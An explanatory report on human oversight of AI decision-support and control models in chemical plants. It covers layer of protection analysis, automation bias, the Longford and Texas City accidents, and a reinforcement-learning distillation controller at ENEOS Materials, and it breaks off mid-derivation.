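# Human oversight of AI decision-support models in chemical and process industries

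## Chemical plants, their models and their layers of protection

Chemical makers, oil refiners and gas processors use machine learning for a growing range of tasks. Machine-learning software derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by a programmer. Some models estimate what is happening inside a reactor or warn that a compressor may soon fail. Others help engineers search a design for hazards, predict whether a substance is toxic, or propose compounds that nobody has made. Most are decision-support models, which means a person sees the output and decides whether to act on it, but a smaller number move valves directly.

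Human oversight here means that someone who could recognise a wrong output looks at it in time to respond. This was already hard to arrange before machine learning. Process engineers have spent decades working out how far to trust controllers, alarms, shutdown systems and operators, all of which sometimes fail, and they have a standard way to calculate it. Plants that depend on these calculations are now starting to use learned models.

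### How a continuous plant runs

Most high-volume chemicals come from continuous processes. Feed enters and product leaves around the clock, with planned shutdowns perhaps once or twice a year. Between shutdowns, temperatures, pressures, flows and levels have to stay within limits while the feed, the weather and the condition of the equipment change.

Control loops do most of the work of keeping a plant at its operating targets. *Understand Advanced Process Control*, a guide from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes the loop as the basic building block of any control system. An instrument measures one quantity, such as the level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with the set point, the value the operators want, and adjusts a valve to close the gap.

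The controller is usually a PID (proportional, integral and derivative) controller. Its output is Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt, where e is the error, the difference between set point and measurement. The first term reacts to the present error, the second keeps adjusting the output for as long as an error persists, and the third responds to how fast the error is changing. An engineer chooses the constants Kp, Ki and Kd. The rule is simple enough that anyone with the training can work out what the controller will do.

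Big sites have thousands of these loops. Shah, Nohr and Patwardhan (2014) describe software that monitors more than 10,000 of them at BASF's chemical site in Antwerp, and about 15,000 PID loops at Saudi Aramco along with 50 applications of model predictive control, a more elaborate method.

Model predictive control is the main form of advanced process control. It is used because variables in a plant affect each other. For example, more steam to a distillation column changes both the top and bottom products, but a single loop handles only one of them. The software uses a mathematical model of the unit, most often a linear one fitted to plant data, to predict how the unit will behave over a period ahead. It finds the series of moves that keeps every variable within limits at the lowest cost, makes only the first move, then takes new measurements and starts again. The moves typically adjust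 the set points of the underlying PID loops. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), the method has become standard in several industries. It is closed-loop control, so it changes the plant without a person approving each move, and plants used it long before anyone proposed neural networks for the same task.

Operators monitor the plant through the distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers spread around the plant and connected to screens in a control room. When a measurement leaves its normal range, an alarm alerts them. If the measurement then passes a fixed limit, an interlock may act automatically, for instance by shutting off the heat. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, advises companies to keep alarms few enough for an operator to act on, since a severe upset can set off more than anyone can read.

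Operators work in shifts and deal with the plant's current state. Process engineers work on longer-term tasks, such as tuning control loops, finding out why a unit is underperforming and redesigning parts of it. Their routines include the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) and management of change. In a HAZOP, a team of specialists goes through the design section by section and asks what could deviate (no flow, reverse flow, too much pressure), what would cause it, what would happen next, and which safeguards exist. Management of change is a review of any alteration to equipment, chemicals or procedures before anyone makes it. For protective systems, HSE says the company must prevent unauthorised modifications, make sure that authorised ones are not "ill conceived", and verify afterwards that the safety function still works.

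### Where the models come in, and who decides

Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, collected 247 industrial uses of AI from HSE staff and from an anonymous survey run mainly through LinkedIn. Health and safety management made up 25.9 per cent of the uses, and control of plant or equipment 21.0 per cent. Just under a third (82) fitted no category. The sample is self-selected and covers construction and transport as well as chemicals, so the shares are weak evidence of how common each use is in a refinery. Between 6 and 11 per cent of entries, depending on the kind of use, gave "don't know" for the type of AI involved.

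Chemical companies use AI models in roughly five ways. The most direct is control. Early warning is probably the easiest to introduce, because it only adds information. A soft sensor, for example, calculates a quantity that no instrument measures from measured ones. Albemarle, a specialty chemicals maker, runs thousands of models that learn how a unit's measurements normally move together and flag departures. In Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*, an Albemarle manager puts the annual savings from all the company's AI and analytics work at more than $150 million. Language models now draft parts of hazard studies. Other models predict toxicity from molecular structure, and some propose new compounds for a laboratory to make.

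These uses differ in what protects the plant when the model is wrong. Alarms, interlocks and relief valves protect against a bad control move, but there are no such safeguards for a hazard that a HAZOP misses, because plants build them only for hazards that someone has written down.

They also differ in what a person has to do, and here three degrees of involvement are useful:

- The model informs. It gives an estimate or a warning, and a person works out what it means and what to do.
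- The model recommends and a person approves. AspenTech, an industrial software company, sells an adviser called AVA that works this way. In its demonstration a crude oil unit is running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. The software simulates changes to one variable after another and ranks the results by how close each comes to the target, and the operator picks one or none.
- The model acts and a person can stop it. Model predictive control already works like this, and so does the learned controller that ENEOS Materials, a Japanese company, runs on a distillation column.

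Warnings, recommendations and closed-loop control differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy, distracted or unsure, a warning or a recommendation changes nothing in the plant, whereas a closed-loop move goes ahead. A system labelled as advisory is in practice closed-loop if the operator approves every recommendation within a second.

HSE's guidance on control systems was written when parts of the main international standard were still in draft. It describes expert systems as normally being support tools for operators, and classes any "learning system" in direct control of a process as novel and requiring its own risk assessment.

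### Layers of protection and their arithmetic

No single safeguard is reliable enough to protect people near a pressurised hydrocarbon, so plants use several. Layer of protection analysis is a method for deciding whether there are enough. Analysts multiply the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each safeguard fails, then compare the result with a target.

Suppose the pressure controller on a distillation column fails and lets the pressure climb. The figures below are the standard ones in Purdue University's training course *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*.

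| Event or safeguard | Assumed failure | Frequency of getting past this point |
|---|---|---|
| Control loop fails | once in 10 years | 0.1 a year |
| Operator responds to an alarm | fails 1 time in 10 | 0.01 a year |
| Automatic shutdown, SIL 2 | fails 1 time in 100 | 0.0001 a year |
| Relief valve | fails 1 time in 100 | 0.000001 a year |

Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 gives 10⁻⁶ a year, or one accident per million years. This just meets the Purdue course's target for an event that could kill several people. The target for a single death is ten times looser, at 10⁻⁵ a year.

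A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how reliably a safety function must work when it is needed. SIL 1 allows 1 to 10 failures in every 100 demands, SIL 2 allows 1 to 10 in every 1,000, and each further grade up to SIL 4 lowers the range another tenfold. The table uses the weakest performance that SIL 2 permits, 1 failure in 100 demands. The grade applies to the whole chain of sensor, logic and valve, which together form a safety instrumented system, separate from normal control. For functions that work continuously, the standards count dangerous failures per hour instead. A relief valve is a mechanical device, and its assumed reliability is based on experience. AIChE uses 1 failure in 100 demands as a screening value, although published figures run from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

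Purdue's course allows the operator's credit in the table only if an alarm sounds where someone is always present, that person has a procedure and training for it, and about 20 minutes remain before the situation becomes dangerous. It allows the credit once, however many alarms ring. HSE also takes 1 in 10 as typical and regards 1 in 100 as the best achievable with exceptional care. AIChE's *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* reports that some practitioners give an alarm no credit, while others give it more than a factor of ten. The operator can also appear in the calculation as a cause, since a wrong or late response can start an incident, as Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) points out.

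The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent. Suppose the controller, the alarm and the shutdown all use the same pressure transmitter, and the controller fails because the transmitter freezes at a normal reading. The alarm does not sound, the shutdown does not start, and only the relief valve is left. The accident frequency becomes 0.1 × 0.01 per year, or one accident per thousand years. That is a thousand times higher than before, although each component is just as reliable.

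*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020) works through a realistic case in which a vessel can overfill with liquid hydrocarbon and burst. The high-level alarm comes from the same loop whose failure starts the event, so it gets no credit as a layer of protection. A second loop could vent the pressure, but it sits in the same control system, so under strict rules it gets no credit either. The remaining factors are the relief valve, which has a failure probability of 0.01, and the chance that somebody is near the vessel, which is one in ten. The result is one death in 10,000 years from this cause. Operator mistakes during start-up add a little more. To reach the company's target of one death in a million years, the automatic shutdown must fail on less than 0.83 per cent of demands, which requires SIL 2. SIL 1 would be enough if the company could show that the second loop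 is reasonably independent, for instance because it runs through separate electronics.

Beedle, a safety consultant who has worked on these studies for two decades, thinks the figures often overstate the risk. A site with 200 loops, each failing dangerously once in ten years, would have a dangerous failure every two or three weeks, and few sites would recognise that rate from their own experience. The one-in-ten-years figure is largely a limit on how reliable an ordinary control system may be assumed to be. HSE sets this limit at 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. "One accident per million years" is best read as the result of a calculation convention, which is useful for deciding whether a plant needs another safeguard but is a poor forecast.

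### Why learned models fit the scheme badly

Layer of protection analysis needs a failure estimate for every item it covers, and nobody can supply one for a learned model in the usual way. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) attributes this to the way software fails. Valves and transmitters fail at random as they wear, at rates engineers have measured. Software does not wear out. It fails systematically, which means that an input that triggers a flaw will cause the same failure every time until someone changes the design. Khlaaf argues that hardware methods suit machine learning even less than they suit ordinary software. One consequence is that three transmitters that vote protect against a random fault in one of them, but three copies of the same model will all give the same wrong answer.

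Testing is a possible way round this, but it is slow. If a device works in all of n independent trials, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails less often than about 3 times in n. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100 therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble the emergencies the device will meet. A control loop that fails once in ten years would take 3,000 years to provide that many. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images* (2024) takes up a similar problem for image classifiers, whose makers must also meet a maximum failure rate.

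Safety standards address systematic failures in ordinary software by prescribing how to specify, write and check it. Learned models, however, have no line-by-line specification to check them against. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), describes a gap between how developers build AI and the methods that conventional safety standards recommend, and looks to alternative safety arguments to fill it.

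Learned models also extrapolate, giving an output even for inputs unlike anything in their training data, often with no sign of the difference. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, warns that a model will be wrong where its training data lack important cases, and that further training on everyday data can make it less accurate for rare but real behaviour. Plants produce little data on such cases because a well-run unit spends almost all its time in normal operation. *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026), a case study on ethylene oxidation, names the scarcity of real failure data as a major challenge, and its researchers generated failures in an industrial process simulator instead. This is sensible, but the model can then learn only the failures that the simulator reproduces.

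Models also lose accuracy through drift, as heat exchangers foul, catalysts age and feed quality shifts. Conventional loops have the same problem and need constant re-optimisation, as Chemical Engineering's *Why control loop optimization is more important than ever* stresses. Retraining can correct a learned model, but ISO/IEC caution that continued learning undermines the earlier verification, because the model moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The plant must then either put each retraining through management of change and repeat the tests, or run a controller or adviser that nobody has validated in its present form.

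ISO/IEC note that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. In April 2026, part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a planned technical specification with the same title as ISO/IEC's report, was still a committee draft. Japan's plant safety guidelines for machine learning limit the SIL that a learned component may carry. Neve argues from practice in *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control* that a shutdown must be deterministic and that a probable answer is unacceptable where high-pressure hydrocarbons are concerned.

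The usual compromise is to keep learned models out of the shutdown system and use them in the first two rows of the table, for normal control or to help the operator, with conventional safeguards behind them. This is sound but has limits. A controller that runs the unit closer to its limits to increase profit may trigger the shutdown system more often than the designers assumed, and HSE expects companies to account for this. An adviser that reads the same faulty transmitter as the controller gives the operator no independent view. In both cases, much depends on the control room operator.

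### What automation leaves for people

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is the classic account of the operator's position and deals mainly with process plants. It describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest, and automation has removed the daily practice that would make a person good at them.

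Operators who stop controlling a process by hand lose their manual skill first. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching screens, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

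Another loss is situation awareness, which means understanding the plant's current state and what will happen next. The term is newer than the paper. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to step in suddenly has no such preparation and must make decisions with very little information.

Watching the automation instead is no easier. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Automatic alarms can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Good control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to correct. If the company installed a computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, no person can check its decisions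 as they happen, and Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task."

She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period every shift or, failing that, train on simulators. If a fault develops within seconds, she argued, the response has to be automatic, and if no reliable automatic response is possible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. This partly answers the objection that companies should simply automate the takeover too, but only for faults that a designer foresaw. She did not think computer advice solved the problem, because an operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who has worked out the sequence, and gets no practice in thinking. The most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may therefore need the largest investment in training.

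Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other people's experiments, some of which point the other way. People did better by hand when controlling a single loop, but better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator with much more going on. Automation seems to help most when the workload is high. Still, the pattern she described has not gone away. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked for persisting ironies in three fields that depend on technology. Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer whom Chemical Processing interviewed in 2026, described two operators who had equipment failures on the same type of unit. One saw that the advanced control system would respond to a rising temperature by cutting the feed, adjusted the model to hold the rate, and was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other could only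 say that the system had cut the feed. An operator once told Strobhar that such control "makes good operators better and bad operators worse".

Bainbridge describes operators who may be unable to check the machine. Operators who are able to check may still accept its output without checking enough, a tendency called automation bias. They may carry out a wrong recommendation, or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Neve recounts a case at an unnamed plant in which an AI tool suggested replacing a thermocouple when the real fault was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the valve still faulty, and a furnace fire followed.

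Distrust is common too. Brian Ashcraft, an engineer at Dow, told Chemical Processing that an operator who cannot explain what a system is doing has to turn it off. When Dow tested AVA on a couple of its controllers, the in-house experts felt that it added little to their existing tools. Ashcraft thought it would be more useful to less experienced staff, who are also the least able to tell when its advice is wrong, but he worried that they would carry out a recommendation without knowing why the unit had changed.

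Respondents to the survey by Chambers and colleagues named over-reliance, complacency and loss of skill among the risks of their own uses of AI. Protection-layer calculations do not yet include these risks. They still use a failure probability of 1 in 10 for the operator, whether the operator is acting on their own reading of an alarm or on a model's suggestion. HSE plans research in 2026/27 on how cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving thinking to a tool, affects human performance in major-hazard industries.

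## Longford and Texas City: two accidents where specialists were missing

The plants at Longford, Australia, and Texas City, in the United States, ran on ordinary controllers, alarms and computer screens, and machine learning played no part in their accidents in 1998 and 2005. The cases are relevant because official inquiries recorded, at times minute by minute, what happened after the owners had moved engineers away, cut training or left a start-up without a supervisor who knew the unit. They are a hard test of Bainbridge's argument that automation leaves people the most difficult tasks and little practice at them. However, the inquiries covered only plants that had accidents, so they cannot show how many others made similar cuts without one.

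### Longford: from a stopped pump to a broken vessel

Esso's plant at Longford processed natural gas for the state of Victoria. On 25 September 1998 a heat exchanger in its oldest unit, Gas Plant 1, broke open. The explosion and fire killed two employees, injured eight and cut off the state's gas. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* reports that 1.4 million households and 89,000 businesses were affected. A Royal Commission reported the following June, and the Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery* quotes its findings at length.

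Gas Plant 1 chilled the incoming gas and washed it with "lean" oil, which absorbed the heavier hydrocarbons and became "rich" oil. Hot lean oil also warmed the cold rich oil in a series of heat exchangers, so the lean oil pumps kept the vessels downstream at a safe temperature. The exchanger that broke normally ran at about 100°C.

The trouble began the night before, when an unusually large flow of liquid arrived from the offshore pipeline. Condensate, the liquid that drops out of gas as it cools, collected in the bottom of an absorber (a tower where oil meets gas) until its level rose above what the instruments could measure. It overflowed into the rich oil and upset the next column, which sent liquid over into the lean oil system. A tank there filled, so its level controller reduced the flow from the pumps, and at about 8.20 in the morning the pumps shut down automatically because the flow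 was too low.

Operators could not restart the pumps, probably because vapour had flowed back through a valve that had stuck partly open. Cold condensate kept moving through the exchangers with no hot oil to warm it. In simulations for the Commission, the vessel reached −20°C within half an hour and −48°C within an hour, cold enough to make its steel brittle. Workers saw ice on it but gave most of their attention to a neighbouring exchanger that had started to leak.

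Late in the morning a supervisor shut the unit down, and staff tried to stop the leak by warming the leaking exchanger with lean oil. One pump started at about 12.17 pm. Hot oil entered the frozen vessel and warmed its shell faster than the adjoining part, and about eight minutes later the weld between them cracked. According to Clarke (2000), about ten tonnes of hydrocarbon escaped within two minutes. The cloud drifted 170 metres to gas-fired heaters, which ignited it.

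When the pumps would not start, the operators should have shut off the flow from the absorbers, but the Commission found that neither they nor their supervisors knew this. A maintenance fitter named Vandersteen did recognise the danger and left just before the explosion. The judge who later sentenced Esso noted that the navy, not Esso, had taught Vandersteen about it. A production co-ordinator also testified that he had realised a very cold vessel could crack on impact. He was trying to reduce the oil flow through the vessel when it broke.

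### What Esso had withdrawn or put off

Engineers worked at Longford every day until 1992, when Esso moved them to Melbourne, two hours' drive away, without assessing the risk. A manager told the Commission that the move was irrelevant, because a data system gave the engineers current and historical readings and the plant manager was an engineer. The Commission disagreed, concluding that telephone calls and site visits did not replace the informal conversations through which operators had learned the limits of their equipment, and that engineers in Melbourne no longer knew the plant closely.

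The details support the Commission's finding. The plant manager was away on the day of the accident. The data system drew on a computerised control system that recorded only about 30 per cent of the instruments in Gas Plant 1. Most of the other process records were paper charts, which the plant did not keep. Esso had a surveillance group, but it worked mainly on engineering projects and did not monitor the running process. Esso had also cut the number of supervisors and given operators more responsibility, but the Commission had difficulty linking this change to the accident.

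Esso also budgeted for a HAZOP of Gas Plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998 but never carried it out, and the Commission found no satisfactory explanation. Planning the HAZOP made matters worse, because a 1994 risk assessment left out process hazards on the assumption that the HAZOP would cover them. Esso then lengthened the interval between assessments, which moved the next one from 1997 to 1999.

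A HAZOP team works through guide words, and Esso's included "no flow", "low temperatures" and "high level", all of which occurred that morning. The Commission thought it "inconceivable" that a HAZOP study would have missed the factors behind the accident. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999) reports that Exxon, Esso's parent, concluded in its internal report only that a detailed study might have identified the low-temperature hazard. There is some reason for this caution, since a 1997 study of a modification noted that condensate could carry over into the rich oil but dismissed this as insignificant.

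After a change in 1992, the Longford plant ran its absorbers colder to recover more ethane, and alarms sounded so regularly that operators treated them as a nuisance. The night before the accident, one operator ran an absorber at a high liquid level and saw no danger in it. Abnormal conditions had persisted almost constantly since 23 September, but the panel operators' log did not mention them, and the outgoing operator did not tell his replacement that the level was off the scale. The alarm for low oil flow was important but had no priority over the others.

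Training had not made up for the missing specialists. One control room operator testified that in 17 years nobody had taught him the critical minimum temperatures of the equipment, according to *Gas commission highlights safety problems* (Spindler, 1999) in the left-wing paper Green Left. An out-of-date manual that nobody used included an instruction to shut down the absorbers on loss of lean oil, but it did not give the reason. In a case study for insurers, the Lloyd's Market Association (2025) stresses the difference between the training a company provides and an operator's ability to diagnose an upset, which the company has to measure separately. Four weeks before the explosion, the plant had lost its lean oil flow in much the same way, but the vessels did not get cold enough to become brittle and nobody reported the incident.

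### Esso's case against its operators

Esso blamed Jim Ward, the panel operator, who had worked there for 19 years. According to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), an outlet sympathetic to the workers, the company argued that he should have known the danger and that his evidence was "evasive". His colleagues staged a sit-in after Esso singled him out in its final submission (Marshall, 1999, *Sit-in at Esso gas plant after worker blamed for explosion*).

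The Commission found that Ward apparently ignored the low-flow alarm and had a colleague close a bypass valve without knowing how high the condensate was. It still rejected Esso's case, because the supervisors did not understand the danger either and no current procedure covered the situation. It attributed the ignorance at both levels to poor training. A jury later convicted Esso of breaches of workplace safety law, and the judge called the events "the responsibility of Esso; no one else". The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, an expert witness at the Commission, reached a similar conclusion in *Lessons from Longford* (2000), which traces the accident to organisational failures that he considers quite ordinary. If he is right, a different operator at the panel would probably have done no better.

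### Texas City: a falling level in a filling tower

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 contract workers and injured 180 people. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reconstructs the morning from control system records and 370 interviews. Operators were restarting a unit after a month of maintenance. The unit included a distillation tower, 52 metres tall, that separated raffinate, a petrol-blending liquid, into light and heavy parts.

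The tower's level transmitter measured only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. The procedure called for filling to 50 per cent of that span, but operators usually went higher because they feared that too low a level would damage the furnace. The night shift stopped at a reading of 99 per cent, when the liquid was already above the top of the span. At 9.51 am the day operator restarted the feed with the outlet valve closed, because a muddled exchange had led him to believe that he should not send heavy raffinate to storage. The tower filled for three hours with almost no liquid leaving it.

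| Time | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.16 am | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11.50 am | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12.42 pm | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1.04 pm | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The readings fell because the furnace was heating the liquid in the tower and making it less dense. The transmitter sensed the apparent weight of a body hanging in the liquid. As the liquid rose, it pushed up harder on the body, which seemed lighter. Once the body was fully submerged, a further rise made no difference and the push depended only on the liquid's density. Tests after the accident showed that the submerged transmitter would read 100 per cent in a liquid with a specific gravity (density relative to water) of 0.705, so its reading when flooded was roughly the specific gravity divided by 0.705. At about 150°C the raffinate had a specific gravity of 0.55,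 and 0.55 / 0.705 is 0.78, which matches the 78 per cent on the screen.

The level transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was used for a different process. If the transmitter had been correctly calibrated for hot raffinate, its reading would have stayed at the top of the scale. Instead, the operator saw the reading fall as the tower warmed, as he expected from earlier start-ups.

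At 1.14 pm the tower overflowed. Relief valves opened and sent liquid to a drum with an open stack. Liquid spouted from the stack until the vapour ignited, probably at an idling truck. The people who died were in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 37 metres from the drum.

### Who could have doubted the reading

A material balance, which compares what goes in with what comes out, would have exposed the error. Feed was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, which, by the Board's figures for the size of the tower, would raise the level nearly 12 metres an hour if nothing left. A faulty flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving, but even at that rate the level would have risen more than 9 metres an hour, enough to fill the transmitter's whole span in ten minutes. But the inflow and outflow were on different screens, the control system did not calculate the balance, and BP had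 not trained its operators to do it.

The operator was running three units alone. BP estimated that this took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift when all three ran normally, and a start-up takes more work. BP had merged two operator posts into one in 1999. A 2001 review called for two board operators at every start-up, but management did not apply this to the tower. The operator had worked 29 consecutive 12-hour days on five to six hours' sleep a night, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board calculated that he had a sleep debt of 43.5 hours. The agency judged that fatigue probably contributed to the accident, in part because the crew kept treating the pressure spikes without asking what caused them.

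At Texas City, the supervisor who knew the unit left at 10.47 am for a family emergency, and nobody with his knowledge replaced him. Two experienced technicians were working on another unit. Between 1998 and 2004 the company had halved the training budget and cut the training staff from 28 to eight.

Experience alone might not have been enough, though. The absent supervisor, who had worked on the unit for 20 years, telephoned shortly after 1 pm and suggested opening a bypass to relieve the pressure, but no one raised the possibility that the tower was too full. Staff were also used to a dangerous practice. In 15 of 19 start-ups over five years, including this one, operators had filled the tower beyond the transmitter's range, and BP had investigated none of the earlier cases.

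The back-up instruments failed as well. An independent switch should have set off an alarm at 78 per cent, but its parts were worn and misaligned. The operator took the lack of an alarm as confirmation that the level had dropped. Another alarm, on the transmitter itself, had been on since 3.09 am, but operators expected it to be on during a start-up. The sight glass, a window for checking the level by eye, had been too dirty to read for years. A layer of protection analysis might well have counted these devices as separate safeguards, but the same maintenance problem, leaking isolation valves, had kept technicians from repairing the transmitter, the sight glass and the switch. BP replaced the valves on the transmitter and sight glass during the shutdown, then started up without repairing either instrument.

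HAZOPs in 1993, 1998 and 2003 did not identify the risk of an overflow. A separate safety review concluded that overfilling was not credible because the level transmitter and alarm would prevent it, but nobody had classed these instruments as safety-critical, so they got little maintenance. The tower also had no automatic shutdown on high level, although HSE had recommended this kind of shutdown after a similar overfilling led to an explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994. A working switch that stopped the feed would have prevented the accident even without an expert present.

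BP emphasised that following the procedures would have prevented the explosion, which is probably true. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that the deviations were established practice and that managers had certified the outdated procedures every year.

### How far the comparison with a learned model holds

Within its span, the transmitter was a usable guide to level. Above the span, its reading depended only on density, and the display gave no sign of the change. A learned model that extrapolates can fail in the same way. If a soft sensor estimates a product's purity from several temperatures, and an unusual feed changes how purity relates to those temperatures, many of the sensor's errors will look normal. A random forest, a common type of model that averages past cases, cannot output a value higher than any it was trained on, whereas a linear model can produce an absurd value that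 is easy to notice.

The transmitter's limits were much easier to state than a model's. They were two heights on a drawing, and investigators could reproduce the false reading with one division. A model with fifty inputs may be outside its applicability domain because of an unusual combination of individually ordinary values, and its errors are seldom as easy to trace. But it is easier to add checks to software. A plant can compare each new set of inputs with the training data and withhold the estimate when they differ too much. It can also run a material balance, which needs no machine learning, alongside the model.

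Routine alarms are likely to be a worse problem with learned models because the faults they look for are rare. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 shifts, a model that detects it 90 per cent of the time and gives a false warning on 1 per cent of normal shifts will produce about ten false warnings and, most likely, one real one over those 1,000 shifts. Operators who learn to dismiss its warnings will be right ten times out of eleven. The alarms at Longford were accurate, because the condensate really was high, but the staff had stopped caring. A model trained on that plant's records would have treated high condensate as normal. Likewise, a model trained on the Texas City start-ups would have treated an overfilled tower as normal, because the tower was overfilled in most of them.

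Hazards that nobody has studied are harder still, and a better detector would not have helped much at Longford. Software trained on normal operation would probably have flagged the cold exchanger within minutes, but the workers could already see the ice on it. They did not know that hot oil could break the exchanger. A system that recommends whatever worked before might well have advised restarting the pumps. The Commission thought a prompt restart at 8.30 would probably have prevented the accident, but by noon a restart was fatal. To tell the two situations apart, someone had to know that cold made the steel brittle, and the plant's records contained no example of it failing.

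It is less clear whether that person must be on site. Plants now record readings from far more of their instruments than Gas Plant 1 did, so a remote engineer can see more than Esso's engineers could. That helps only if watching the process is part of the engineer's job and operators know when to call. A model also adds to what the engineer must understand. At Texas City, a process engineer could have found the fault by arithmetic, but questioning a learned model's output may take knowledge of both the process and the training data. Some companies, such as the petrochemicals producer Borouge, are giving operators wider responsibilities as they bring in AI. The Commission said Esso should have done a risk assessment before making this kind of change.

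## ENEOS Materials: a learned controller on a distillation column

In January 2022, a learned model began controlling two valves that govern the liquid level in a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant of ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber. Nobody approves its individual moves. The accidents at Longford and Texas City both involved a liquid level that had risen beyond what the instruments could measure. Yokogawa, which supplied both the model and the plant's control system, calls the Yokkaichi system the first direct control of a chemical plant by AI, based on its own market survey (Yokogawa, 2022). Early reports name JSR as the owner because ENEOS bought the business from JSR in April 2022.

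### Two valves and an uneven supply of heat

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Its heat comes partly from steam, which is expensive, and partly from waste heat captured from other processes. The supply of waste heat varies, as a Yokogawa vice president explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*. Operators had to use as much waste heat as possible while holding the liquid level steady, because swings in the level affect the product's purity. Rain or a sudden change in air temperature could disrupt the column's operation.

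They adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, or nearly a hundred times a day. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports this figure from a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Yokogawa sponsored the coverage.

Plant staff had tried and failed to automate the valves through the DCS and with advanced process control. Yokogawa says that PID loops work poorly when several disturbances occur at once, and that advanced process control works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in the feed. That is plausible for this column, but the companies give few details of the earlier attempts, so an outsider cannot tell whether a better conventional model would have worked. Sakura said the team looked for a process that still needed frequent manual action and left alone the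 loops that already worked well.

### How the controller learns

The model uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually favours those that lead to high scores. Researchers at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology first developed the approach behind FKDPP for robots. With Yokogawa, they adapted it to process plants and presented FKDPP in a 2018 paper on controlling a model of a vinyl acetate plant. FKDPP combines a method called Dynamic Policy Programming with a kernel and a factorial treatment of the actions.

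The state, s, is the set of measurements the controller receives at a given moment, which at Yokkaichi includes the outdoor temperature. An action, a, is one choice from a finite list, such as opening a valve by one step. The policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The reward, r, is the score for a single time step. The program's objective is to maximise the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

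People decide what the reward measures, and much of the process knowledge enters the controller through that choice. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, the professor at Nara who co-developed the algorithm, describes reward design as the key to the method. In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan says the engineers set boundaries for the controlled variables and penalize the program for moving away from the desired outcome.

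The companies have described the reward only in general terms, but an invented example shows why the details matter. Suppose the reward deducts 1 point for each per cent the level is off target, and c points for each tonne of steam used per hour. A move that saves 4 tonnes an hour but lets the level drift 3 per cent off target loses 1 point overall if c is 0.5 and gains 1 point if c is 1. Someone reviewing the controller without knowing c can see what it does, but cannot tell whether it is making the intended trade-off.

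Dynamic Policy Programming adds a penalty for departing from the previous policy. Tsurumine and Matsubara (2022), in *Goal-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration for Robotic Cloth Manipulation*, set out the mathematics. At each step the method subtracts this amount from the reward:

(1/η) · Σₐ π(a|s) · log[π(a|s) / π̄(a|s)]

Here π̄ is the previous policy. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The constant η sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller η means smaller changes. The program keeps a preference P(s,a) for each action in each state and updates it as follows:

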